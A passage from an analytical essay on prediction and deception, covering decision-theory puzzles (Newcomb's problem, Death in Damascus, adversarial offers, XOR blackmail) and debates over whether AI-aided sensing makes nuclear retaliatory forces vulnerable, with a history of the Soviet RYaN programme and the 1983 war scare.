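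Daniel and colleagues conclude from historical cases that deceptions almost always benefit those who attempt them. Both these cases and counts of how often deception and surprise occur together have a selection problem, because successful deceptions become famous and lies that nobody noticed may leave no trace. Suppose deceivers made 100 attempts and achieved surprise in half. If historians learned of all 50 successes but only 10 of the failures, their records would show surprise in 83% of cases. Commanders may also attempt deception mainly when surprise is already likely. Testing Axelrod's claim would require comparing periods with better and worse observation, not just counting successes.

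A recent American operation at least shows how his mechanism could work. In June 2025 the United States sent some B-2 bombers west across the Pacific while seven others flew east, with little radio contact, to bomb nuclear sites in Iran. Flight trackers and news outlets followed the western group, which General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said was a decoy. A decoy works only if someone sees it, and thirty years earlier few people outside governments could have followed those aircraft across an ocean. But Israel had been attacking Iran's air defences for more than a week, so the eastern group might have arrived unopposed even if nobody had followed the decoy.

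## How someone who expects to be predicted should choose

If a predictor learns someone's actual choice before she moves, as a spy or a simulation allows, his choice affects what she does, and he can plan for her reply. His problem is harder if she forecast his choice earlier, perhaps from his habits, and has already acted. He can't change her move, but she probably expected whatever he chooses. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether that should affect his choice.

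### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor offers a man two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. Yesterday she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted he would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted he would take both. Her predictions are right 99% of the time.

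Someone who follows causal decision theory considers what his choice would cause. His choice can't change whether the million is already in the opaque box. If p is the probability that it is there, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so he takes both whatever p is. Someone who follows evidential decision theory considers what his choice indicates. If he takes only the opaque box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so he expects $990,000. If he takes both, it is only 1% likely to be there, so he expects $11,000. He therefore takes only the opaque box.

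The causal value of an act a is Σ P(s) · u(a, s), where u is the payoff and the sum runs over states of the world s that the person choosing can't affect, such as what is in the box. The evidential value replaces P(s) with P(s | a), the probability of s given that that person does a. Weirich (2015), reviewing the philosopher Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as one between aiming for good effects and aiming for good news.

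In a third approach, policy-level theories, a person picks the rule for choosing that would serve him best if the predictor had already read it. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor fills the opaque box if his rule is to take only that box, so he takes only that box.

Causal theorists have to explain why people who follow their advice usually leave with $1,000 while others leave with a million. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* recounts two of their answers. James Joyce argues that the comparison is unfair because the two groups faced different options. People who take both boxes usually had a choice between $1,000 and nothing, while people who take one usually had a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper say that a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

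These answers are hard to refute because the two sides disagree about which comparison matters. Critics of the causal theory have therefore looked for cases where it gives advice that even its supporters would find hard to accept.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper themselves introduced a troublesome case in 1978. They adapted it from an old story, which *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death at his door. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

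Death wrote the appointment in his book weeks earlier, using highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if he goes to the city named there. This is a game of matching pennies in which Death wins if the two choices match, except that Death has already made his choice.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) suppose that the man values his life at $1,000, the trip to Aleppo costs $1, and Death always predicts his choice correctly. If the man is 90% sure that he will stay in Damascus, he should be 90% sure that Death will be there too. By causal reasoning, staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once he expects to flee, he should expect Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better again. An evidential reasoner avoids this reversal because he expects to die whichever city he chooses, so he stays and saves the dollar.

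Some causal theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best, by causal reasoning, to someone who knows he will make it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but choosing either city fails it. Harper pointed out that if the trip is free, tossing a fair coin to decide between the cities passes, because a man who knows he will toss the coin has no reason to think Death is more likely to be in one city than the other.

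Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that takes time. The man becomes more confident that he will do whatever currently looks better, revises his beliefs about Death to match, and compares the cities again. He may swing back and forth, but under plausible assumptions he ends up at an equilibrium. There, with the $1 fare, he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, and each city is worth $499.50 to him. Armendt's reason for deliberating this way is that a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs a person has when he makes it, including beliefs about what he is about to do.

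Causal decision theorists disagree about what the man should do at the equilibrium. Joyce allows him to go to either city or to toss a coin. Soares and Levinstein read Frank Arntzenius as holding that the theory determines only what the man should believe. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's approach often depends on a mistaken calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

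None of this helps the man survive. At the equilibrium, he thinks he has about an even chance of surviving in either city, although he knows that Death always predicts correctly. If he breaks the tie with a mental coin toss that Death has foreseen, he always dies, and about half the time he also pays for the trip.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed offers the man a way to survive. Travel is now free, but for a small fee a merchant will toss a truly random coin to choose the city. Death can predict whether the man will pay for the toss but not how the coin will land.

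Suppose the fee is $1, and let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. To a causal reasoner, staying in Damascus is worth $1,000a and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000(1 − a). These add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more. The coin gives him an even chance wherever Death is, so it is worth $500 minus the fee, or $499. The coin is therefore never his best option, whatever he believes about where Death is. Yet half of the men who buy it survive, compared with none of those who don't.

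Lu defends the causal theory by arguing that the story must explain how Death can predict people so well but not a coin, and that trying to explain this makes the case for buying the coin doubtful. But it isn't very mysterious that someone could predict people and not a coin. Someone who had studied O'Neill's card players could have exploited their habit of switching too often without learning anything about how a coin would land. Death's predictions don't have to be perfect either, because the coin is worth buying as long as he finds a little over half of the people who choose for themselves.

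Soares and Levinstein think the causal theory fails here because it treats Death's location as unrelated to the man's decision. They propose a policy-level theory called functional decision theory, in which the man regards his choice as the output of a procedure and assumes that a good predictor has run the same procedure, or one much like it. Death would be in Aleppo if the procedure's output were "Aleppo", but would have to guess if it were "buy the coin", so the man buys the coin.

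They also describe a case without a coin, in which the man has a third option of climbing Mount Olympus. The climb costs $1,001, but if he dies there he gets to talk with the gods, which he values at $1,501. His payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

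Both cities give a higher payoff than the mountain wherever Death is, so a causal reasoner never climbs. But since Death is always right, men who choose a city get 0 and men who climb get 500.

Soares and Levinstein admit that functional decision theory is incomplete. It needs an account of what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, and of how similar two procedures must be for the theory to treat their outputs as linked. The second gap matters for ordinary predictors. A tennis receiver who expects the server to switch sides doesn't reason anything like the server, so it is unclear whether the theory would treat the receiver's forecast as depending on the server's decision. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who criticises the theory, also rejects its starting point. He thinks that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational even though the people who do it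 usually end up poorer.

### The adversarial offer

A causal reasoner can at least say that Newcomb's predictor and Death had already decided his fate before he chose. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which he could walk away without paying anything, yet makes a choice that loses money.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and they both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

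The buyer reasons causally. If she predicted that he would take one box, the other contains $3, and if she predicted that he would take neither, both do. Since at least one box is full either way, he must think one of them has at least a 50% chance of being full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it.

But whichever box he takes, she probably expected him to take it. The box contains money only when she was wrong, which is 25% of the time. It is therefore worth 75 cents on average, and he paid $1 for it, so he loses an average of 25 cents. The buyer can work this out too. Once he has paid, his choice is evidence about what the boxes contain, and he agrees with her that he overpaid.

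An evidential reasoner doesn't buy, because he expects to lose 25 cents on either box. A functional reasoner doesn't buy either.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller tells the buyer that she will offer him the boxes on Tuesday unless he pays her 20 cents now. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. An evidential reasoner would also pay on Monday if he knew he would reason causally on Tuesday.

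### Replies to the offer

The seller needs only slightly more than 50% accuracy, because she can adjust the prize, so a causal theorist can't easily object that nobody can predict a careful buyer well enough. Suppose she is right 54% of the time, about as often as someone would be by betting that an average male tennis player will switch sides on his next serve. If she cuts the prize from $3 to $2.10, some box still looks worth at least $1.05, but buyers collect only about 97 cents on average. If the buyer is a computer program whose code she has read, she can predict its choice every time unless it has a source of randomness that she can't predict.

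Randomising works well against the offer as described. If the buyer chooses a box with a coin that the seller can't predict, his box is full at least half the time, and he gains at least 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory gives him no reason to toss the coin, because tossing it can at best tie with choosing the box he currently thinks more likely to be full. If one box always contains an extra cent, even a tie between the boxes may not lead him to use a fair coin.

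The seller can also punish randomising. She may not be able to predict how the coin will land, but she may see him toss it and then empty both boxes. His average results are then:

| | Seller ignores coins | Seller empties the boxes if he tosses one |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the box that looks better | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buys a box chosen by coin | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

A causal reasoner would see that tossing the coin makes her empty the boxes, so he would stop tossing it and go back to losing 25 cents. Causal theorists could insist that he should always be able to randomise in secret, but then they are rejecting the problem, and people do sometimes face opponents who can tell whether they are tossing a coin. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) finds it hard to justify choosing at random at all without accepting some difficult consequences.

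Requiring a ratifiable choice, one the buyer would still prefer once he knew he would make it, doesn't help much. If he knows he will take one box, he would rather have the other. If he knows he will take neither, he should expect both to be full and want to buy. Only tossing a fair coin to choose between the boxes is ratifiable, and even that isn't if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts he will toss it.

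Another solution is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday. On Monday, planning to buy nothing is clearly better than paying 20 cents to avoid the offer, so he no longer takes the certain loss. But without the Monday stage he still buys a box, because the seller made her prediction before his first decision. Such plans can also depend on trivial details. In one version of the idea, a man facing Newcomb's problem takes one box if, before the predictor examined him, he happened to decide whether to eat a peppermint, and both boxes otherwise.

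A more promising repair drops the assumption that he assigns a single probability to each box. He could consider several possibilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each option by its worst case. He would then buy neither box, though he would still take both in Newcomb's problem. But this rule may also lead him to refuse good bets. If a seller chose at random which box to fill and he didn't know how she had chosen, he might turn down an average gain of 50 cents.

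A buyer might also refuse because he dislikes risk, since causal reasoning may still give him only an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon uses risk aversion to defend the causal theory against a similar case, but accepts that it can't be the whole answer. Risk aversion gives only limited protection against the adversarial offer. With 75% accuracy, the seller still profits from any prize below $4, so she can offer what looks like an even chance of gaining nearly $3 or losing $1.

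Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their case devastating for causal decision theory in its usual form, and none of the repairs seems to rescue the theory without changing it substantially. The simplest reply to the seller is to refuse the deal, which avoids any loss whether or not the seller penalizes buyers who choose by flipping a coin. But not everyone can refuse. The man in Damascus has to be somewhere tomorrow, and a general expecting an invasion has to put his troops somewhere.

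### When the predictor has aims of her own

Newcomb's predictor has no stated reason to give away millions, and few people will ever meet one. But the seller has a reason to look for predictable people who reason causally, because she makes money from them. If a buyer starts tossing a coin to decide, she can start emptying boxes, and if he always refuses, she has no reason to keep making the offer. How a person chooses therefore affects which offers he gets as well as how he does on each one.

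Evidential reasoners are vulnerable to a different trap, which Soares and Levinstein call XOR Blackmail. Suppose a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then receives a letter from a greedy but honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true and whose predictions are always right. He explains that he sends the letter only if the house is sound and he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or if the house has termites and he predicts that she won't.

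If she pays, the house must be sound and she loses $1,000, but if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner therefore pays, even though paying doesn't get rid of any termites. Suppose 10 of 100 houses have termites, whatever their owners would do about the letter. If all the owners would pay, the predictor writes to the 90 with sound houses and collects $90,000. If they would all refuse, he writes to the 10 with termites and collects nothing.

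Causal and functional reasoners both refuse to pay. An evidential reasoner, who treats her own choice as evidence, pays. Her way of reasoning earns a million dollars from Newcomb's predictor, but here it only gives the sender a reason to write to her. She pays only because she decides after the letter arrives. If she could settle on a rule before any letter came, she would also choose to refuse.

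A rule of refusing discourages a blackmailer only if he can read it and hasn't already committed to sending letters regardless. If each side tries to fix its rule before the other does, they may end up in the kind of commitment race Kokotajlo warns about.

A predictor with aims also decides when a prediction is worth paying for. Newcomb's problem becomes one of the simulation games of Kovařík and colleagues if the man writes down his choice and seals it in an envelope before the predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box. She can pay $5 to look inside the envelope before she decides. She earns $100 if she fills the box for someone who takes only that box, or leaves it empty for someone who takes both, and otherwise earns nothing. In this version, his choice affects the contents whenever she looks, so causal and evidential reasoning agree.

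As in the trust game, both players randomise in one equilibrium. He takes both boxes 5% of the time, which makes looking worth exactly $5 to her. She looks one time in a thousand, because taking both boxes gains him $1,000 but costs him the $1,000,000 if she looks.

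## Whether better prediction makes nuclear forces easier to destroy

The crew of a mobile missile launcher has much the same problem as the man in Damascus. They will probably die if the enemy predicts where the launcher will be tomorrow. If the missile is nuclear, the danger extends beyond the crew, because an enemy who can predict where every launcher will be may think it safe to start a war.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities or economy. A country's retaliatory force is the nuclear weapons it expects to still have for retaliation after such an attack. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives three reasons why these weapons have been so hard to eliminate. They are small enough to hide, missile defences don't stop all of them, and each one does so much damage that missing even a few could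 be catastrophic. A disarming strike, which aims to leave the other side unable to retaliate, therefore has to destroy nearly all of them.

Countries protect their retaliatory forces by putting missiles in hardened silos, hiding them, and having a lot of them. Prediction matters mainly for the hidden ones, because a launcher on a forest road or a submarine on patrol will have moved by the time a warhead arrives. Silos don't move, so an attacker needs only an accurate enough warhead to destroy one.

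### Why one sighting isn't enough

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough to hit it. The attacker also has to send the position to a weapon, and the weapon has to reach the launcher.

Suppose a launcher can travel at 30 kilometres an hour and a warhead lands 20 minutes after the attacker sees the launcher. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of 314 square kilometres. If the warhead destroys launchers up to 2 kilometres away, a shot at a random point in that area has about a 4% chance of success. If the warhead takes 40 minutes to arrive, the chance is about 1%. Now suppose the attacker has learned from months of watching that launchers from this base always stop at one of four clearings. One shot then has a 25% chance of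 success, even if the attacker hasn't seen the launcher that day.

According to Press, the United States spent decades collecting this kind of knowledge about Soviet submarines. It watched them in peacetime to learn their patrol areas, preferred routes and communication habits, placed sensors where they were likely to pass, and practised following them. He stresses that constant observation gives "streams of data rather than snapshots". During some periods of the Cold War, the United States was trailing every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know which side was ahead. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because they can go from being a country's safest weapons to its most vulnerable without any sign of the change.

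The crew of a mobile launcher can protect itself by choosing its hiding places at random. But it needs fuel, contact with its commanders, and roads that can bear the launcher's weight, so it has fewer places to hide than there appear to be on a map. Like the card players, it may also tend to avoid repeating its last choice.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their clearest evidence is an estimate, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today.

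That improvement compounds when an attacker fires several warheads at each silo. In 1985 an attacker could usefully fire only two, because the explosion of one could destroy the next. If each had a 9% chance of destroying its silo, an attack on 200 silos would have left about 166 intact. According to Press, better accuracy has largely removed the two-warhead limit. Three warheads per silo, each with a 90% chance, would leave an average of 0.2 silos out of 200 if their failures were independent. A warhead that lands twice as close can also be one-eighth as powerful, so an attack would kill fewer civilians. Press thinks this might lower inhibitions against attacking.

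The evidence on hidden forces is less exact. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that the same search would be easier now because the United States has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process what they collect much faster. Some sensors detect the vapours that leak from a building or the vibrations of a passing vehicle. Artificial intelligence helps pick out moving vehicles from the background.

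They expect the strongest countries to keep forces that can survive an attack, but weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so. They acknowledge that finding concealed forces is still a major challenge.

### How good the forecasts must be

An attacker who finds most of a country's launchers may still be far from a successful disarming strike. Suppose the country has 20 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker destroys every launcher she finds. If she finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two survive on average, and the probability that she finds all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If she finds each with probability 0.99, that probability rises to about 82%.

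| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

She also has to hit what she finds. If a shot at a launcher whose position she knows succeeds 95% of the time, her 82% chance drops to 29%. Missile defences improve her chances, because they can stop some surviving missiles. If she finds each launcher with probability 0.9 and her defences stop half of the missiles fired by the launchers she doesn't find, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 12% to 36%.

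Press describes a long disagreement among experts about whether gambles like an 82% chance would tempt anyone. Optimists think even a small chance of losing a city or two will deter almost any leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on a desperate leader in the middle of a war, so retaliation must be practically certain. Press notes that nearly all nuclear-armed countries have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces.

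### Shared habits and shared mistakes

These figures are based on the assumption that finding one launcher doesn't help the attacker find the others. But launchers may share a base and follow the same rules about where to hide, and an attacker who learns those rules may find them all.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that she has learned the rules, in which case she finds all 20 launchers. Otherwise, she finds none. She still has a 90% chance of finding any given launcher, and an average of two survive. But she now has a 90% chance of destroying them all, compared with 12% when she found each launcher independently of the others.

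The owner can undo this by giving different groups of launchers different rules, which the attacker has to learn separately. With two groups, her chance of finding every launcher falls to 81%, and with four it falls to 66%. If each launcher has its own rules, the chance falls back to 12%, even though no single launcher is harder to find. Press recommends similar variety across a whole arsenal, with some weapons in hardened sites and others on the move, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once.

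The attacker can have a shared weakness too. Suppose she has a 99% chance of finding each of 20 launchers, but there is a 10% chance that the owner can hide all of them at once, perhaps by corrupting the program that combines her sensors' reports. That risk lowers her chance of finding them all only from 82% to 74%, but it raises the average number of survivors from 0.2 to about 2.2, because one time in ten all 20 survive.

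An attacker who practices tracking launchers in peacetime might not discover that their owner can deceive her, because the owner has good reason to save such a trick for a real attack. She could then be badly surprised even if she had always tracked the launchers successfully, which fits Axelrod's claim that better observation may leave more room for deception.

### The case that deception will keep up

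Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that artificial intelligence could greatly affect deterrence even if it doesn't make retaliatory forces vulnerable. He expects states to use it to build what he calls fog-of-war machines, which confuse an enemy about the battlefield with, for example, forged radio signals, false radar returns, computer-generated pictures and objects designed to fool image-recognition programs. The methods that might find a submarine also help its owner hide it, because the owner can use them to check which false traces look real. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* says that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

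Collecting more data may not help a searcher overcome deception, as Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book. Some of the data may be false, so the searcher needs a theory of which data to ignore. She can't get that theory from the same data, and any further data she uses to support it may also be false.

Suppose half the garages on a base contain a launcher. A heat sensor reports warmth 90% of the time when there is a launcher inside and 10% of the time when there isn't. One report of warmth raises the probability of a launcher from 50% to 90%, and a second independent report raises it to almost 99%. Now suppose the owner puts heaters in half of the empty garages. However many readings the attacker takes, she can learn only whether a garage is warm, and two-thirds of the warm garages contain launchers. She can work out that fraction only if she knows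 how often he uses heaters, which the sensor doesn't measure.

A different sensor might distinguish a heater from an engine, and the owner would then have to fake what that sensor detects too. Geist and Press disagree about whether the owner or the attacker is likely to win this race. Press replies that early AI programs were easy to fool, but machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noisy data and will improve as it gets more data to learn from. Lin sides with Geist, arguing that the owner knows his equipment better than the attacker does. The owner can simulate her attack and test ways of defeating it, while she has to plan without knowing which he will choose. When radar made bombers visible, for example, air forces learned to fly low, jam the signals and drop chaff, strips of material that create false echoes.

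Geist also draws on computer science to argue that the calculations needed to work out what is happening on a battlefield can grow faster than the computing power available to do them. There are about 500 billion billion ways to put 20 launchers in 100 garages, for example. Each new observation rules out some possible arrangements of the enemy's forces, but it also has to be reconciled with all the other observations.

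Lin notes that this result applies to the worst cases. Typical cases may be manageable, and a computer can often find an approximate answer much more quickly than an exact one. This is less reassuring for an attacker than for most computer users, because her opponent will try to create the worst cases and an approximate answer that locates 18 of 20 launchers isn't good enough. But she needs only the 20 positions, not a complete picture of the battlefield, and she may be able to look for them one at a time. The argument from false data is therefore stronger, because false data can mislead her even about a single garage.

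### Attacking data and judgment

The third position comes from the economics of technology. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning has made prediction cheaper and therefore made good data and clear judgment more valuable, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper. By judgment they mean deciding what matters and how much, which in game theory would mean setting the payoffs. They expect opponents to respond by attacking data and judgment.

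The earlier essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the goal is easy to define. Machines do well at logistics, where both conditions usually hold. If the goal is clear but the data are poor, a machine may hit the wrong target with high confidence. If the data are poor and the goal is hard to define, as in strategy, people still have the advantage.

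A disarming strike aims to destroy every launcher, but whether to attempt one is a matter of judgment. Someone has to decide whether an 18% chance of retaliation is acceptable, and whether the crisis might end peacefully if both sides wait. Even a perfect forecast of where the launchers will be can't settle those questions. The data are also poor, because nobody has ever carried out such a strike against a nuclear-armed country.

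Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will "change the problem". A country whose launchers are no longer safe in the forest could move them into a city. The attacker might still find them, but would have to decide whether to kill the people living around them. The country could also try to divide the attacker from its allies or persuade the attacker's public that the war is wrong. These methods can work even if the attacker knows exactly where the launchers are, whereas Geist's fog-of-war machines try to prevent the attacker from knowing that.

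Their argument draws on business uses of AI and the history of military technology, so it supports a general expectation more than any estimate of whether launchers will survive. They predict long, inconclusive wars, but a nuclear strike could be over in an hour. That leaves little time to change the attacker's mind once the strike has begun, so attacks on judgment would have to succeed beforehand.

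### The fear of being struck first

Better forecasts of where an enemy's weapons are can make war more likely even if neither side wants it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how a small chance of attack might grow because each side fears the other's fear, and whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it.

A simple example shows how better prediction could make striking first more attractive. Suppose a country loses 100 if it suffers a surprise attack and nothing if there is peace. If it strikes first, it loses 80, because many of the enemy's missiles survive. If it thinks the other side will attack with probability p, its average loss from waiting is 100p, so it should wait unless p is above 80%. Now suppose both sides learn to predict where the other's launchers will be, and the loss from striking first falls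 to 10. Each should then strike if p is above 10%.

Suppose each side thinks there is a 12% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Both wait if the penalty for striking first is 80, but both strike if it is 10. If the chance is only 8%, both can wait, but only if each expects the other not to strike out of fear. A country that expects the other to strike out of fear does better by striking first, which gives the other side reason to fear it.

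In this example the fear doesn't grow gradually. It changes nothing until it crosses the threshold, and then it leads straight to war. The gradual growth that Schelling called a multiplier can arise if a country becomes more likely to attack as it becomes more afraid. Suppose the probability that each side attacks is 5% plus half of the probability it assigns to an attack by the other. If both estimates are correct,

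p = 0.05 + 0.5p,

so p is 10%, twice what it would be without the fear. If each side reacts more strongly, so that the 0.5 becomes 0.8, p is 25%.

A reliable warning system can reduce these fears, but attacks are so rare that most alarms may be false. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 1 in 1,000, and a system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1% of peaceful months. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is coming is only 9%. In the example above, a country that loses 80 by striking first can safely wait for more evidence, but one that loses only 10 is already close to its threshold.

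In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that an officer using a more impressive system might trust it too much to do the same.

### A programme to forecast an attack

By then the Soviet Union was also trying to forecast an American attack before anyone launched a missile, through a programme called RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"). *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes it using documents from the Stasi, the East German secret police, which worked on the programme with the KGB. In 1979 a KGB institute began to develop methods for detecting preparations for a first strike, and Soviet leaders announced the programme at a secret KGB conference in May 1981.

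The idea was that a government planning a nuclear war would have to do many things that spies could see. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a list of 20 tasks, including checking blood bank stocks, finding possible evacuation sites, and watching the people who would make nuclear decisions, as well as the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue had 292 indicators, divided into political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic signs, some of which concerned the White House car park. The KGB created 300 posts for the work.

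Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a declassified American report on a Soviet computer model that used "over 40,000 weighted elements" to assess the danger.

Watching so many indicators makes false alarms unavoidable. The Stasi thought it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. If each had a 5% chance of looking suspicious in an ordinary month, about 11 would look suspicious in an ordinary month, on average. The KGB therefore had to know how much weight to give each one, and it had no earlier nuclear surprise attacks to learn from. Horowitz points out that anyone training an AI system to detect a nuclear attack today would have the same difficulty and need to rely on simulated data.

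Some indicators were also badly chosen. According to the Nuclear Museum, the KGB asked its officers in Britain to watch the price of blood at donor centres, although British donors weren't paid. But Jones, who studied the full catalogue, thinks the catalogue makes the programme look more sensible than its reputation suggests. The programme's watchers had discovered, for example, the two specially equipped planes from which an American president could command a nuclear war.

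The way Moscow asked for reports distorted them further. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that officers had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more, in what Gordievsky called a vicious circle. If an officer saw nine quiet weeks and one busy one but reported only the busy one, his superiors would receive only signs of war from him. The KGB's own instructions were enough to cause this distortion without NATO planting false evidence.

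People inside the programme saw some of these problems. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German spy chief Markus Wolf that the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise. He also spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf wrote that they had to keep checking whether developments amounted to a crisis. But the monthly reports continued until April 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

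### The dispute about 1983

Historians disagree about how close this system came to causing a war. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise used a new message format. American aircraft had also flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence in a larger series of manoeuvres that autumn. The RYaN catalogue listed large troop movements and major changes in communications as warning signs. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its officers urgent telegrams reporting an alert at American bases that had not happened and suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

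*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study by Fischer, concluded that the Soviet war scare was real. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time of Able Archer and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly. The Stasi documents partly support Miles, because they show that East Germany didn't begin systematic collection for RYaN until 1985. But the KGB had sent instructions to its London station in 1983, and according to the American report quoted by Business Insider, Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on their computer model during the scare.

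A similar dispute concerns the missiles that the Soviet Union feared most. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* says the American Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in less than 10 minutes. But the first of them became operational only in December 1983, a month after the exercise (Unredacted, 2017). Soviet planners knew the missiles were coming and could still have feared them in November, but the missiles couldn't have been part of an attack that month.

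The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, accepts that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but argues that there is plenty of evidence of a greater risk of war through miscalculation. This seems fair. The documents clearly show that the KGB was looking for signs of an attack, and they give some reason to think that Soviet leaders were afraid. They don't show that anyone was about to act on a RYaN forecast, and Schaefer and colleagues had no RYaN report from November 1983 to consult.

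American leaders couldn't be sure either. In March 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether their talk was just propaganda. The National Security Archive suggests it was both. A frightened government also has good reason to advertise its fear, so that its opponent will be more careful.

### Evidence that could decide between them

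Horowitz finds reasonable arguments on both sides and concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear forces less secure. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and sensors could detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But an attacker would have to track all the launchers at the same time across a large country while their crews tried to hide them. Underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate from deep water. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a very large number of sensors.

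He thinks the effect of AI will depend on how confident states are in their retaliatory forces. A confident state has little reason to take dangerous risks, such as automating its early warning or preparing to launch before an attack arrives. A state that doubts its forces may take those risks even if its doubts are mistaken, and Horowitz expects people to overestimate new technologies when they first appear. This makes Geist's argument less reassuring, because even if deception hides the launchers from an attacker, their owner may not know that it has worked. Press notes that even sceptics about AI accept that states will become less sure that their forces can survive.

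Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, because opponents will still corrupt the data and governments will still misread or politicise intelligence. RYaN is a good example of politicised intelligence, although Brenner's warning applies to attackers as well as to those who fear attack.

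Lieber and Press would have a much stronger case if searchers could repeatedly find nearly all of a country's launchers at once, in trials where the launcher crews knew about the search and could use any trick to defeat it. Geist's view would gain support if searchers did well until the crews tried a new deception, and the searchers then took a long time to recover. Goldfarb and Lindsay would be right if most failures came from corrupted data or from disagreement about what to do with a correct forecast, and if opponents put more effort into causing those failures than into hiding.

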